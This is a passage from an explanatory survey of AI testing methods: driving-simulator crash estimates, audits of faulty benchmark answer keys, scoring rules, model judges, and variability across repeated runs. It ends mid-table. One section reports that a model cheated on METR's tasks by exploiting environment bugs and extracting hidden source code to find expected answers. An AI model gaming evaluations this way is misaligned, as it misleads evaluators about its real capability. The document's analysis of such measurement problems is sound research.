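Suppose another driver runs a red light on one approach in 100,000, and the tested car hits one in five of those drivers. The true rate is two crashes per million approaches. If the program makes red-light running 3,000 times as common, it happens on 3% of approaches, so 10,000 approaches produce about 300 such drivers and 60 crashes. Each crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash, so the total is 0.02 per 10,000 approaches, which is again two per million. Plain simulation would need 500,000 approaches on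 average to produce one crash. Liu and colleagues also multiplied probabilities by 3,000, but capped the results at 10% for collisions at intersections and 1% elsewhere.

After about 3,500 laps, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan was 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about a thousandth of that. The method wasn't essential for a system this poor, because 32,000 miles of unaltered simulation would have produced about 96 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. A car as safe as a human driver would need 32 million simulated miles for the same precision.

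The weighting corrects for the extra danger that the program adds, but not for mistakes in the model of traffic. If real drivers run red lights five times as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes from running red lights will be five times too low. As evidence that their model is realistic, Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, very close to the real figure. But they had calibrated the model on the same crash data, so this is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction for another city would be.

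Three other choices affect the estimate. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users instead of having it detect them with cameras and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), so the crash rate reflects its driving decisions but not errors in detection. They also excluded laps in which it got stuck. The simulator counts impacts below 5 miles an hour, which many human drivers never report. The true ratio of Autoware's crash rate to that of human drivers may therefore be well above or below 1,000, but these choices are unlikely to have made a safe system look unsafe.

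The laps also revealed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout and the two cars were in a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path, then stopped and did not move again. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. At a junction, Autoware gave way to a car facing a red light, because the module that predicts other vehicles' movements ignored traffic lights.

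### Four autopilots in calculated critical situations

Testers can create difficult cases without causing false rejections by calculating the cases from what the car can do. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* to test InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which use neural networks to turn sensor data into a path or directly into steering and braking. They first measured how quickly each autopilot could brake and accelerate in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They then used these measurements to calculate the point at which it becomes safe to go instead of waiting.

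Suppose a car needs 5 seconds to cross a junction where it must give way, and the speed limit is 5 m/s. An approaching vehicle can cover 25 metres in that time, so the car can go only if the vehicle is farther away than that. The researchers tested distances on both sides of this boundary, where a wrong decision is most likely. They also put a stationary vehicle beyond the junction, so that the car needed room to stop on the other side.

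The same autopilot drove both the ego vehicle and the approaching one. Since each vehicle had a safe option, any crash was the autopilot's fault. The oracle also checked that the two vehicles were never in the junction together and that the ego vehicle didn't stop inside it. It distinguished waiting from going, because a car that never moved would otherwise pass every safety check.

All four autopilots did badly, even though none could exceed 23 km/h:

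- Merging onto a main road went best, with relatively few accidents.
- Only InterFuser could change lanes, and it crashed in 119 of 730 runs (16%). The others stayed in their lane even when changing was safe.
- At junctions where they had to give way, all four failed far more often than they succeeded. LMDrive often turned right instead of going straight on, and sometimes drove onto the pavement.
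- At traffic lights, InterFuser and MILE had good scores, while Transfuser never crossed and LMDrive failed throughout.

InterFuser's good score at traffic lights may have been a false acceptance. In these tests, the light turned yellow just as the car had to either stop or cross, and crossing was the safe choice. When Li and colleagues tested InterFuser with a light that was already red, it drove through. They suggest that it may have passed the earlier tests only because its driving policy didn't stop for red lights.

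### Comparison with the usual leaderboard

Developers usually compare these autopilots on the CARLA Leaderboard, which uses routes of roughly a kilometre with other traffic and staged hazards. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian gets the same score, 50, as a car that drives half the route without a violation and then stops.

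Li and colleagues also ran the autopilots on four sets of Leaderboard routes. InterFuser came first and Transfuser second on all four sets, yet Transfuser caused more accidents in normal traffic than any other autopilot. MILE scored only 10 out of 100 on one set, although it was one of the two better autopilots in the critical situations. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no merging accidents on the Leaderboard routes, but all four autopilots had them in the calculated tests.

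Part of the difference arises because the Leaderboard's penalty for an accident is the same whoever is at fault. Other vehicles caused 25 of 104 accidents in normal Leaderboard traffic. The Leaderboard's pedestrians appear at least 12 metres ahead and cross at more than 3 m/s, which is running speed. On one set of routes, MILE had accidents in 55 of 116 such encounters, far more than the other systems. Some of these accidents may have been unavoidable, because the simulated pedestrian keeps a constant speed and can run into the side of the car.

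The Leaderboard did expose simple faults that the critical tests were not designed to find. It recorded autopilots running stop signs and lights that had been red for a while. On these routes InterFuser usually reacted to a red light, but it tended to stop in the middle of the road, well before the junction, and often waited through several light cycles. Someone choosing between these four autopilots would probably reject them all, but would need both kinds of test to judge them.

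### Measuring coverage and diversity

Marliere and colleagues want developers to document coverage at every level: which functional scenarios they chose, which road users and conditions these include, what range each parameter has, and which values the testers ran. A missing functional scenario is the most serious gap. If nobody thinks of pedestrians away from marked crossings, testing more speeds at marked crossings won't show how the system responds to them.

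Crash records offer one way to measure coverage at the top level. Liu and colleagues calculate that their 14 scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes in the operating domain. But people caused nearly all of those crashes, usually by not paying attention. Automated systems fail in other ways, such as turning right when the route goes straight on, that human crash statistics would not have led a tester to look for.

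Testers can't run every combination of values. Liu and colleagues draw on covering suites from software testing, which are small sets of tests that together contain all the required combinations. In the earlier example with 120 combinations of weather, light, speed and pedestrian position, 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once. Those tests can still miss a fault that appears only when rain, darkness and high speed occur together.

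The diversity of a test set is the degree to which its tests differ from one another. A hundred crossing scenarios that all start at distances between 25 and 26 metres have very little diversity. Testers can measure diversity by how far apart the parameter values are or by how many different behaviours the tests provoke. The second measure is often more useful, because scenarios with very different parameter values may test the same driving decision.

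Any grid of tests also leaves gaps between its points, and predicting the results there requires an assumption about the system. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* identifies two common ones. Testers assume that an autopilot is rational, meaning that if it passes a difficult test it will pass an easier one. They also assume that it is determinate, meaning that if it completes a manoeuvre it would also succeed when starting partway through. The paper reports that most of eight open autopilots lacked these properties.

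The automated driving system InterFuser was tested merging from a standstill with the approaching vehicle 15 metres away. With 200 metres of free road ahead, it merged safely in all five runs. With 240 metres, which should be easier, one run in five ended in a crash. Safe merges at the shorter distance therefore did not establish that the longer one was safe.

### From simulator to track and road

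A simulator can differ from the road in what the sensors receive, how the car moves and how other people behave. Its output can also vary between runs. Li and colleagues found that CARLA's camera images varied slightly even when nothing in the simulated world had changed. To separate this variation from the autopilots' own, they gave each autopilot identical sensor data. Three were consistent, but LMDrive still behaved differently from run to run, partly because it uses a random sample of its lidar points.

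PRISSMA found similar variation in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When the testers replayed one scenario ten times, it behaved slightly differently each time. In a standard test with a car braking ahead, it hit the car at speeds that varied between runs. Marliere and colleagues attribute this to the AI, but replaying a scenario can't by itself rule out the simulator as a cause.

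The project planned to gather evidence in three stages, first in simulation, then on a closed track and finally on public roads. Between the simulation and track stages, it used a "vehicle in the loop", a real car that responds to virtual surroundings. Testers can run the same scenario in pure simulation and with the real car, then compare the car's path, pedal commands and detected distances to measure the simulation's error.

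Liu and colleagues ran a similar test at Mcity, where a real Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual cars. The Lincoln had crashes like those in the simulation, for example with a car that ran a red light. But they again gave Autoware the positions of the other cars, so the agreement is little evidence of how well its sensors work. They also tested a Tesla with its own sensors against a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms, and it passed all ten cases. Even if these had been a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

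On PRISSMA's track near Paris, the testers tried three standard scenarios with one car before the measured tests. Two had a pedestrian crossing the road and one had a cyclist riding ahead. The car failed both pedestrian scenarios, and the testers dropped them as not relevant to that car. It then passed the cyclist scenario ten times out of ten. The measured results for the standard scenarios therefore show only passes and leave out the car's failures with crossing pedestrians. When the testers varied speeds and positions in two scenarios, the car avoided a collision without the driver's help in nine out of ten runs of one and eight out of ten of the other.

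For public roads, the project chose a three-kilometre route between railway stations in Paris, divided it into 50 sections and looked for those where the vehicles, roadside equipment and data made a test possible. Choosing sections this way was sensible for a trial, but it favours places that suit the technology. Marliere and colleagues don't treat good performance as sufficient proof of safety at any stage. They also want an audit of how the developer identified hazards and designed the system to deal with them.

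### Approval rules

Approval authorities also combine several kinds of evidence. Régnier and colleagues compare five "pillars" from a United Nations framework: virtual tests, track tests, real-world tests, audits, and monitoring of vehicles in service. Monitoring can reveal situations that nobody included in the scenarios.

The European Union published Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles in August 2022. That version covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated parking. Its requirements include rules for normal traffic, critical situations, technical failures and the limits of the operating domain. Régnier and colleagues point out that none of the requirements mentions AI. An approval test can therefore treat the driving system as a black box. Marliere and colleagues recommend adding scenarios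 the system has never encountered, to keep developers from tuning it to known tests. In one such trial, a car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a cyclist, and the tested car slowed and followed the cyclist safely.

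## Audits of answer keys and scoring rules

A driving simulator can detect a collision automatically, but for many other outputs testers have no equally dependable way to judge correctness. This is the test oracle problem, and it is often worse for AI than for ordinary software. A payroll program must follow written tax rules, so a tester can work out the right result by hand. Developers tend to use AI for tasks that nobody can reduce to written rules, such as summarising a contract.

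Testers therefore rely on answer keys, software tests and judges, all of which make mistakes. An oracle may reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. Suppose a system answers a proportion a of the questions correctly, and the oracle accepts a proportion s of the right answers and f of the wrong ones. Then

score = s × a + f × (1 − a).

If the oracle accepts 95% of correct answers (s = 95%) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%), a system that is right half the time scores 50%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A system that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%. About 72% of the stronger system's recorded failures are correct answers that the oracle rejected, compared with 5% of the weaker system's. The questions that the best models keep failing are therefore a good place to look for mistakes in the answer key.

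### How five wrong references can reverse a ranking

If a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong for five of them, a perfect system scores 95. Suppose that system A answers 96 questions correctly, including those five. System B answers 92 correctly and makes the same five mistakes as the key:

| | Faulty key | Five questions removed | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 91 of 100 (91%) | 91 of 95 (95.8%) | 96 of 100 (96%) |
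| System B | 97 of 100 (97%) | 92 of 95 (96.8%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |

System B scores higher than both system A and the perfect system. B may have made the same error as the person who wrote the key, or it may have seen the key in training. Even if B's five wrong answers differed from the key's, it would score 92 and stay ahead of A. Removing the faulty questions doesn't restore the true order either, because A outperforms B only on those questions.

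This is an extreme case. If all the systems do equally well on the faulty questions, the errors lower every score by the same amount and don't change the ranking.

### Software tests that reject correct code

In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, an AI model receives a description of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code to solve it. The oracle is a set of software tests hidden from the model. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

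Many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unsuitable tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. When the best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the resulting audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

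They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or 82 of them:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution with another function name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and covered work that the description didn't ask for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults together. The model received a description of only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
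- The other seven problems had various flaws.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500. If none of them were solvable and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. Because of how OpenAI chose the problems, the audit also provides little evidence of how often the tests accept wrong code.

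GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning text shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions word for word. A success on a problem that can't be solved from its description may therefore be evidence of memory rather than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

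OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

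This figure does apply to the whole public set, although it leaves out any faults that the filter missed. Besides overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions, the reviewers found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, but a pass rate of 80.3% means the model passed about 587, so at least 105 of the tasks it passed were broken. Tests that are too lenient can account for at most 69 of those, so the model probably guessed or remembered what the tests required in some of the others. The benchmark can therefore reject good code and accept bad code in the same run, and the total score doesn't show which happens more often.

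### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Software tests check what a program does, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgments. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR (2026) concludes that the maintainers would not accept roughly half of the contributions that had passed the tests.

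Maintainers are also inconsistent and might reject code that they or a colleague accepted before. According to LeadDev, the researchers therefore mixed in human-written patches known to be good, without telling the maintainers which ones they were. If maintainers accept 80% of these patches and 40% of the AI-written ones, the adjusted acceptance rate is 40% divided by 80%, or 50%.

METR doesn't present its result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises code after a maintainer comments on it. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the study shows that a 60% pass rate on the benchmark doesn't mean a company could use 60% of the code without further work.

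A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers accepted, 18 produced the promised improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Although 28 of the changes came with tests, in 17 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had achieved anything.

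### Mathematics and physics problems

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and a program compares the model's answer with the stored one. At launch, Epoch AI planned more expert review and larger rewards for people who found errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them.

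The final figure was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems and lists the changes made in June:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores were therefore roughly right for ranking models but understated how much mathematics the models could do. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private so that models can't learn the answers. This probably also let errors last longer, because few outsiders could check the problems.

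Checking a proof can be easier than checking an answer. For a newer set of 68 problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The remaining risk is that the problem has been translated into Lean incorrectly. For example, if the translation leaves out the condition that a number must be greater than 1, a model might prove the statement by using 1. AI wrote 18 of the 68 translations, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may contain errors.

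Faculty members and graduate researchers audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, they attributed 194 to the benchmark, for example because the reference answer was wrong or the question left out a necessary assumption. They attributed another 95 to the program or model that graded the answers, and only 19 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

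In one grading error, a model was asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. It answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 shows, but the scoring program measured how much the expressions differed in form and gave the model's answer a score of zero. In another benchmark, a question about a magnetic material didn't say which of two conventions to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

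The corrections changed the order of the models on PHYBench, the benchmark with the rope question:

| Model | Original score | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol moved from last place to first, but it now leads Gemini by less than one question out of 87. The more important change is that a 20-point gap disappeared.

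### Which items the auditors recheck

Ansari and colleagues audited four of the six benchmarks by checking only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and they removed the faulty ones. This saves experts' time but favours that model. If a system passes 60 of 100 questions and auditors remove 20 that it failed, its score rises to 75% whether or not those questions were faulty.

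Ansari and colleagues cut HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, from 202 questions to 116. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the average number of questions it solved fell slightly, from about 96 to 91. Nearly all of the improvement comes from having fewer questions, so its validity depends on whether the removals were justified. On PHYBench, the average number solved rose from 26.5 of 100 to about 78 of 87, which removal alone can't explain. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often answered the removed questions correctly, so they didn't just remove questions it couldn't solve.

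Auditors can reduce this bias by including questions that the models passed. *From Small to Large* (2026) does so in an audit of medical questions that twelve models had answered. The 612 audited questions were all 107 that every model had missed, 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model had answered correctly. The auditor was another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw neither the twelve models' answers nor which group a question came from. It flagged 136 keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, upheld 125 of the flags. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order unchanged, except that two tied models separated by 0.3 points.

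The Deception Benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, asks models whether a piece of code is vulnerable to attack. AWS checks the answer key before using it. According to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026), several reviewers check each label without seeing the others' verdicts, and people settle the remaining disagreements. AWS repeats this until reviewers dispute fewer than 3% of the labels, and doesn't score samples that stay in dispute. People also checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors. By the rule of three, this suggests that fewer than about 3% of the labels are wrong, which would still allow nearly 300 errors among the 9,695 scored samples. Leaving out disputed samples makes the key more accurate, but it may remove the code that security teams find hardest to judge.

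### The effect of the scoring rule

Even when an answer key has no mistakes, the rule for comparing outputs with it can greatly change the score. Machine translation systems scored about 35% when evaluators accepted only one translation of each sentence, and over 70% when human judges decided which translations were acceptable. "The meeting starts at noon" and "The meeting begins at twelve" may both be correct, but only one can match a single reference. The lower figure is mainly useful for comparing systems, and even then a system loses points for correct translations worded differently from the reference.

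METR had to choose between rules when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It uses a "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that a model completes half of the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three results from the same data:

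| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model completes a task by permitted means, but underestimates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the hidden answer as equivalent to solving the task. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

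METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's ability. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on detecting the cheating, since both rules count undetected cheating as a success.

### Relations between outputs

When testers have no reference for a single output, they can sometimes use metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a speech recogniser should produce the same transcript for a recording and a slightly quieter copy of it. A tester can check this with thousands of recordings without knowing what anybody said, and any difference means at least one transcript is wrong. The merging tests of InterFuser used the same idea, since extra free road ahead should not make a merge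 more dangerous.

The method can't detect an error that affects both outputs equally. A recogniser that transcribes every recording as "turn on the light" always passes the volume test. The relation may also be wrong. Replacing "boy" with "girl" in an English sentence may change articles and adjectives in the French translation as well as the noun, so a tester would be wrong to assume that only one word should change. Testers therefore need several relations and have to check that each one holds for the inputs they use.

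### Agreement between systems

Another substitute is to give the same question to several systems and investigate when they agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance tried this with twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

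The method is therefore good at finding some errors but misses many. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same set, but the models' answers all differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases, so the method would have missed the other 51 (60%). A looser criterion catches more errors but requires more manual checking. For several statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every question that at most one model had answered correctly. This revealed two wrong keys in a high-school exam, but other flagged questions were difficult or depended on an image.

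Agreement between models is weaker evidence of an error in the answer key when the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were wrong on the same question about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers paired their answers at random. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes hand checks of three disputed science questions. Independent evidence indicated that the key was wrong for only one of them. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed a wrong option twice.

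The risk that a unanimous answer is wrong grows with the difficulty of the questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that eight answers to a medical question were often identical, and that 13.4% of these unanimous answers were marked wrong on one common benchmark and 79.0% on a much harder one. Some answers marked wrong may have been right, because the answer keys could also contain errors. Telling the model to argue against its own answer changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it contrary evidence from documents reversed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

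### Rubrics and model judges

For essays, advice and other open-ended outputs, evaluators often replace the reference answer with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for medical advice might give points for naming a likely cause, mentioning side effects and saying when to see a doctor. The total can hide a serious error. A reply that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria but recommends a dangerous dose would score 90%, unless the rubric treats such a dose as an automatic failure. Developers can also raise a model's score without improving its advice by training it to include whatever earns points.

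Evaluators increasingly use language models to apply rubrics because human judges are slow and expensive. How well this works depends on the judge and the question. *XYBench* (2026) compares model judges' labels with human labels for how well a reply dealt with a user's misconception. For two of the judges, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.38 to 0.87 across the labels. One judge tended to report that a reply had identified the misconception when it hadn't, which would inflate scores for that skill.

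*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) gives the errors of three model judges on about 1,000 short answers, with a pass mark of 3.0:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 | 154 |
| DeepSeek | 86 | 73 | 159 |
| Qianwen | 44 | 125 | 169 |
| All three combined | 53 | 103 | 156 |

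GPT's errors cancel out, so it gives the correct overall pass rate even though about 15% of its individual verdicts are wrong. This may be good enough for estimating an average, but not for telling a particular student whether they passed. Combining the judges didn't help, because all three were wrong on the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about four.

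Evaluators who know a judge's error rates can correct the average. Rearranging the formula for an imperfect oracle gives

a = (score − f)/(s − f).

If a hand-checked sample shows that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a system that scores 69% is actually right (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 70%, of the time. This correction fails if the judge's error rates differ for the next system. If that system is also right 70% of the time but writes more convincing wrong answers, the judge may accept 40% of them, which raises the score to 75%. The formula would then give 79%, so evaluators need to check a sample of each new system's answers by hand.

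## Experiments that vary the stimulus, the setting and the run

Even with a perfect answer key, a score covers only the inputs that the evaluator tried. How well it predicts performance on other inputs depends on how regularly the system behaves. In the OECD chapter, Avrin calls the behaviour of AI systems largely "non-convex" and non-linear, and concludes that evaluators can't measure it at a few points and then interpolate between them or extrapolate beyond them. He considers human behaviour much less chaotic.

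A system can perform acceptably at two tested settings and fail between them. Suppose a car's sign reader must recognise at least 90% of road signs, and testers measure 98% at 10 metres, 96% at 20, 94% at 30 and 92% at 40. Interpolation gives 95% at 25 metres, but the true figure there could be 60%, perhaps because the software switches between two zoom levels at that distance. The region of acceptable performance would then not be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region can pass outside it, and the four measurements wouldn't reveal this. Testers could find the drop by measuring at every metre, but ten factors with five settings each have nearly ten million combinations (5¹⁰).

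An apparent gap can also arise by chance. If the reader succeeds 90% of the time at every distance, testers who try ten distances once each have a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. InterFuser's merging results could also be due to chance, because an autopilot with a 10% crash rate at both 200 and 240 metres of free road would produce exactly the same results about one time in five. Experimenters therefore have to repeat tests as well as vary them.

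### The same task in other words and formats

Testers can look for irregular behaviour by changing something that shouldn't affect the right answer, as metamorphic tests do, and measuring the effect on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues did this with their 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, the general-assistance benchmark, and 26 from τ-bench, the customer-service one. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. In separate runs they renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

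Failing tools and new formats did little harm to most models' performance. Paraphrasing did more, and its effect varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service task allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the harm from a misreading. In a web search, a slightly different reading can send the agent to different pages, and the error then grows. The results support Avrin's argument only for some models and tasks. They also don't show that AI is more erratic than people, who also misread instructions and didn't take the same tests.

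The robustness score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. Because of the cap, an agent that the change doesn't affect will score below 1 on average. If by chance it solves 16 of 26 tasks before the change and 14 after, it scores 0.88, but if it solves 14 before and 16 after, it scores 1 rather than 1.14. Repeated runs reduce this error. An agent that loses five tasks and gains five others also scores 1, so comparing results task by task is more informative.

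Experimenters must also check that changing the input doesn't change the right answer. In *Évaluation de la Robustesse des LLM*, Grina and Kalashnikova propose testing models that extract facts from calls for tenders by adding typing errors to about 8% of the characters, translating the text into another language and back, or giving the model an English version. In their illustration, the typing errors turn the client's name from "Laboratoires PharmaBio" into "Laboratoirs PharmaBio". A model that copies the name as written would no longer match the reference. At an 8% error rate, a 21-letter name has an 83% chance of containing at least one error, so a lower score may partly reflect this mismatch rather than a weakness in the model.

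### The same input again

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary when they repeat the same tasks, using the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It tested three models with two versions of the surrounding software and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Each of the 12 combinations ran ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The benchmark's flawed tasks make the absolute scores doubtful, but the flaws matter less for measuring variation because every run used the same tasks and tests.

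The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word. Small rounding differences in parallel computation can change a word, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that word. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text. Temperature 0 can also lower performance. With one version of the software, the model DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

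The variation between runs is large compared with many reported improvements. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two equally good models has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a 3-point lead from one run of each is weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.7 points.

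Average results can stay steady while individual results change a lot. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 operations research tasks (problems such as planning and scheduling). The average pass rates changed only modestly between runs, and easy tasks consistently had higher pass rates than hard ones. But the model solved 47 tasks at least once and only 14 in all three runs. Averages over many tasks may therefore be regular enough to interpolate even when results on individual tasks are not.

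### Average success and success every time

A company that uses an agent for the same job every day needs it to succeed repeatedly. Three imaginary agents, each with an average success rate of 80% over ten tasks, show how much this can differ from average success. The table gives the expected share of tasks that each agent completes on every one of k attempts, when the attempts are independent:

| Agent | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
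|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes eight tasks, never the other two | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always completes six, and the other four half of the time | 80% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Completes every task 80% of the time | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

Only the last row follows the formula pᵏ, where p is the average success rate. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the outcome can change each time a task is repeated, but the task's probability of success stays the same, and that probability differs between tasks. The correct calculation raises each task's probability to the power k and then averages the results. This average is never lower than pᵏ and is often much higher. In the SWE-bench experiment, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4% with the other version of the software. For five successes out of five, pᵏ gives 0.5%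 of the tasks, while the estimate from its ten runs is 15.5%.

Even for a single task, pᵏ holds only if the attempts are independent. The probability that all of them succeed is

P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given the first) × …

and this equals pᵏ only if each later factor is also p. Suppose an agent fails at a task only when a company database is down, which happens on one day in five. Five attempts on five unrelated days all succeed with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. Five attempts on the same day all succeed with a probability of 80%, because the database is either working for all of them or for none. A tester who runs all five in one afternoon will therefore overestimate how dependable the agent is over a week. An agent that keeps notes between attempts also breaks the assumption, since its first attempt may help with the second.

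Evaluations can create this kind of dependence by accident. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 attempts per task and treats them as independent, but it counts failed connections to the model as failed attempts. A short outage could therefore spoil several attempts at the same task.

In October 2026, Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four current models eight attempts at each of 25 simulated banking tasks, such as reconciling payments. A full pass required the agent to meet every requirement:

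| Model | Average success | Passed all eight times | Passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
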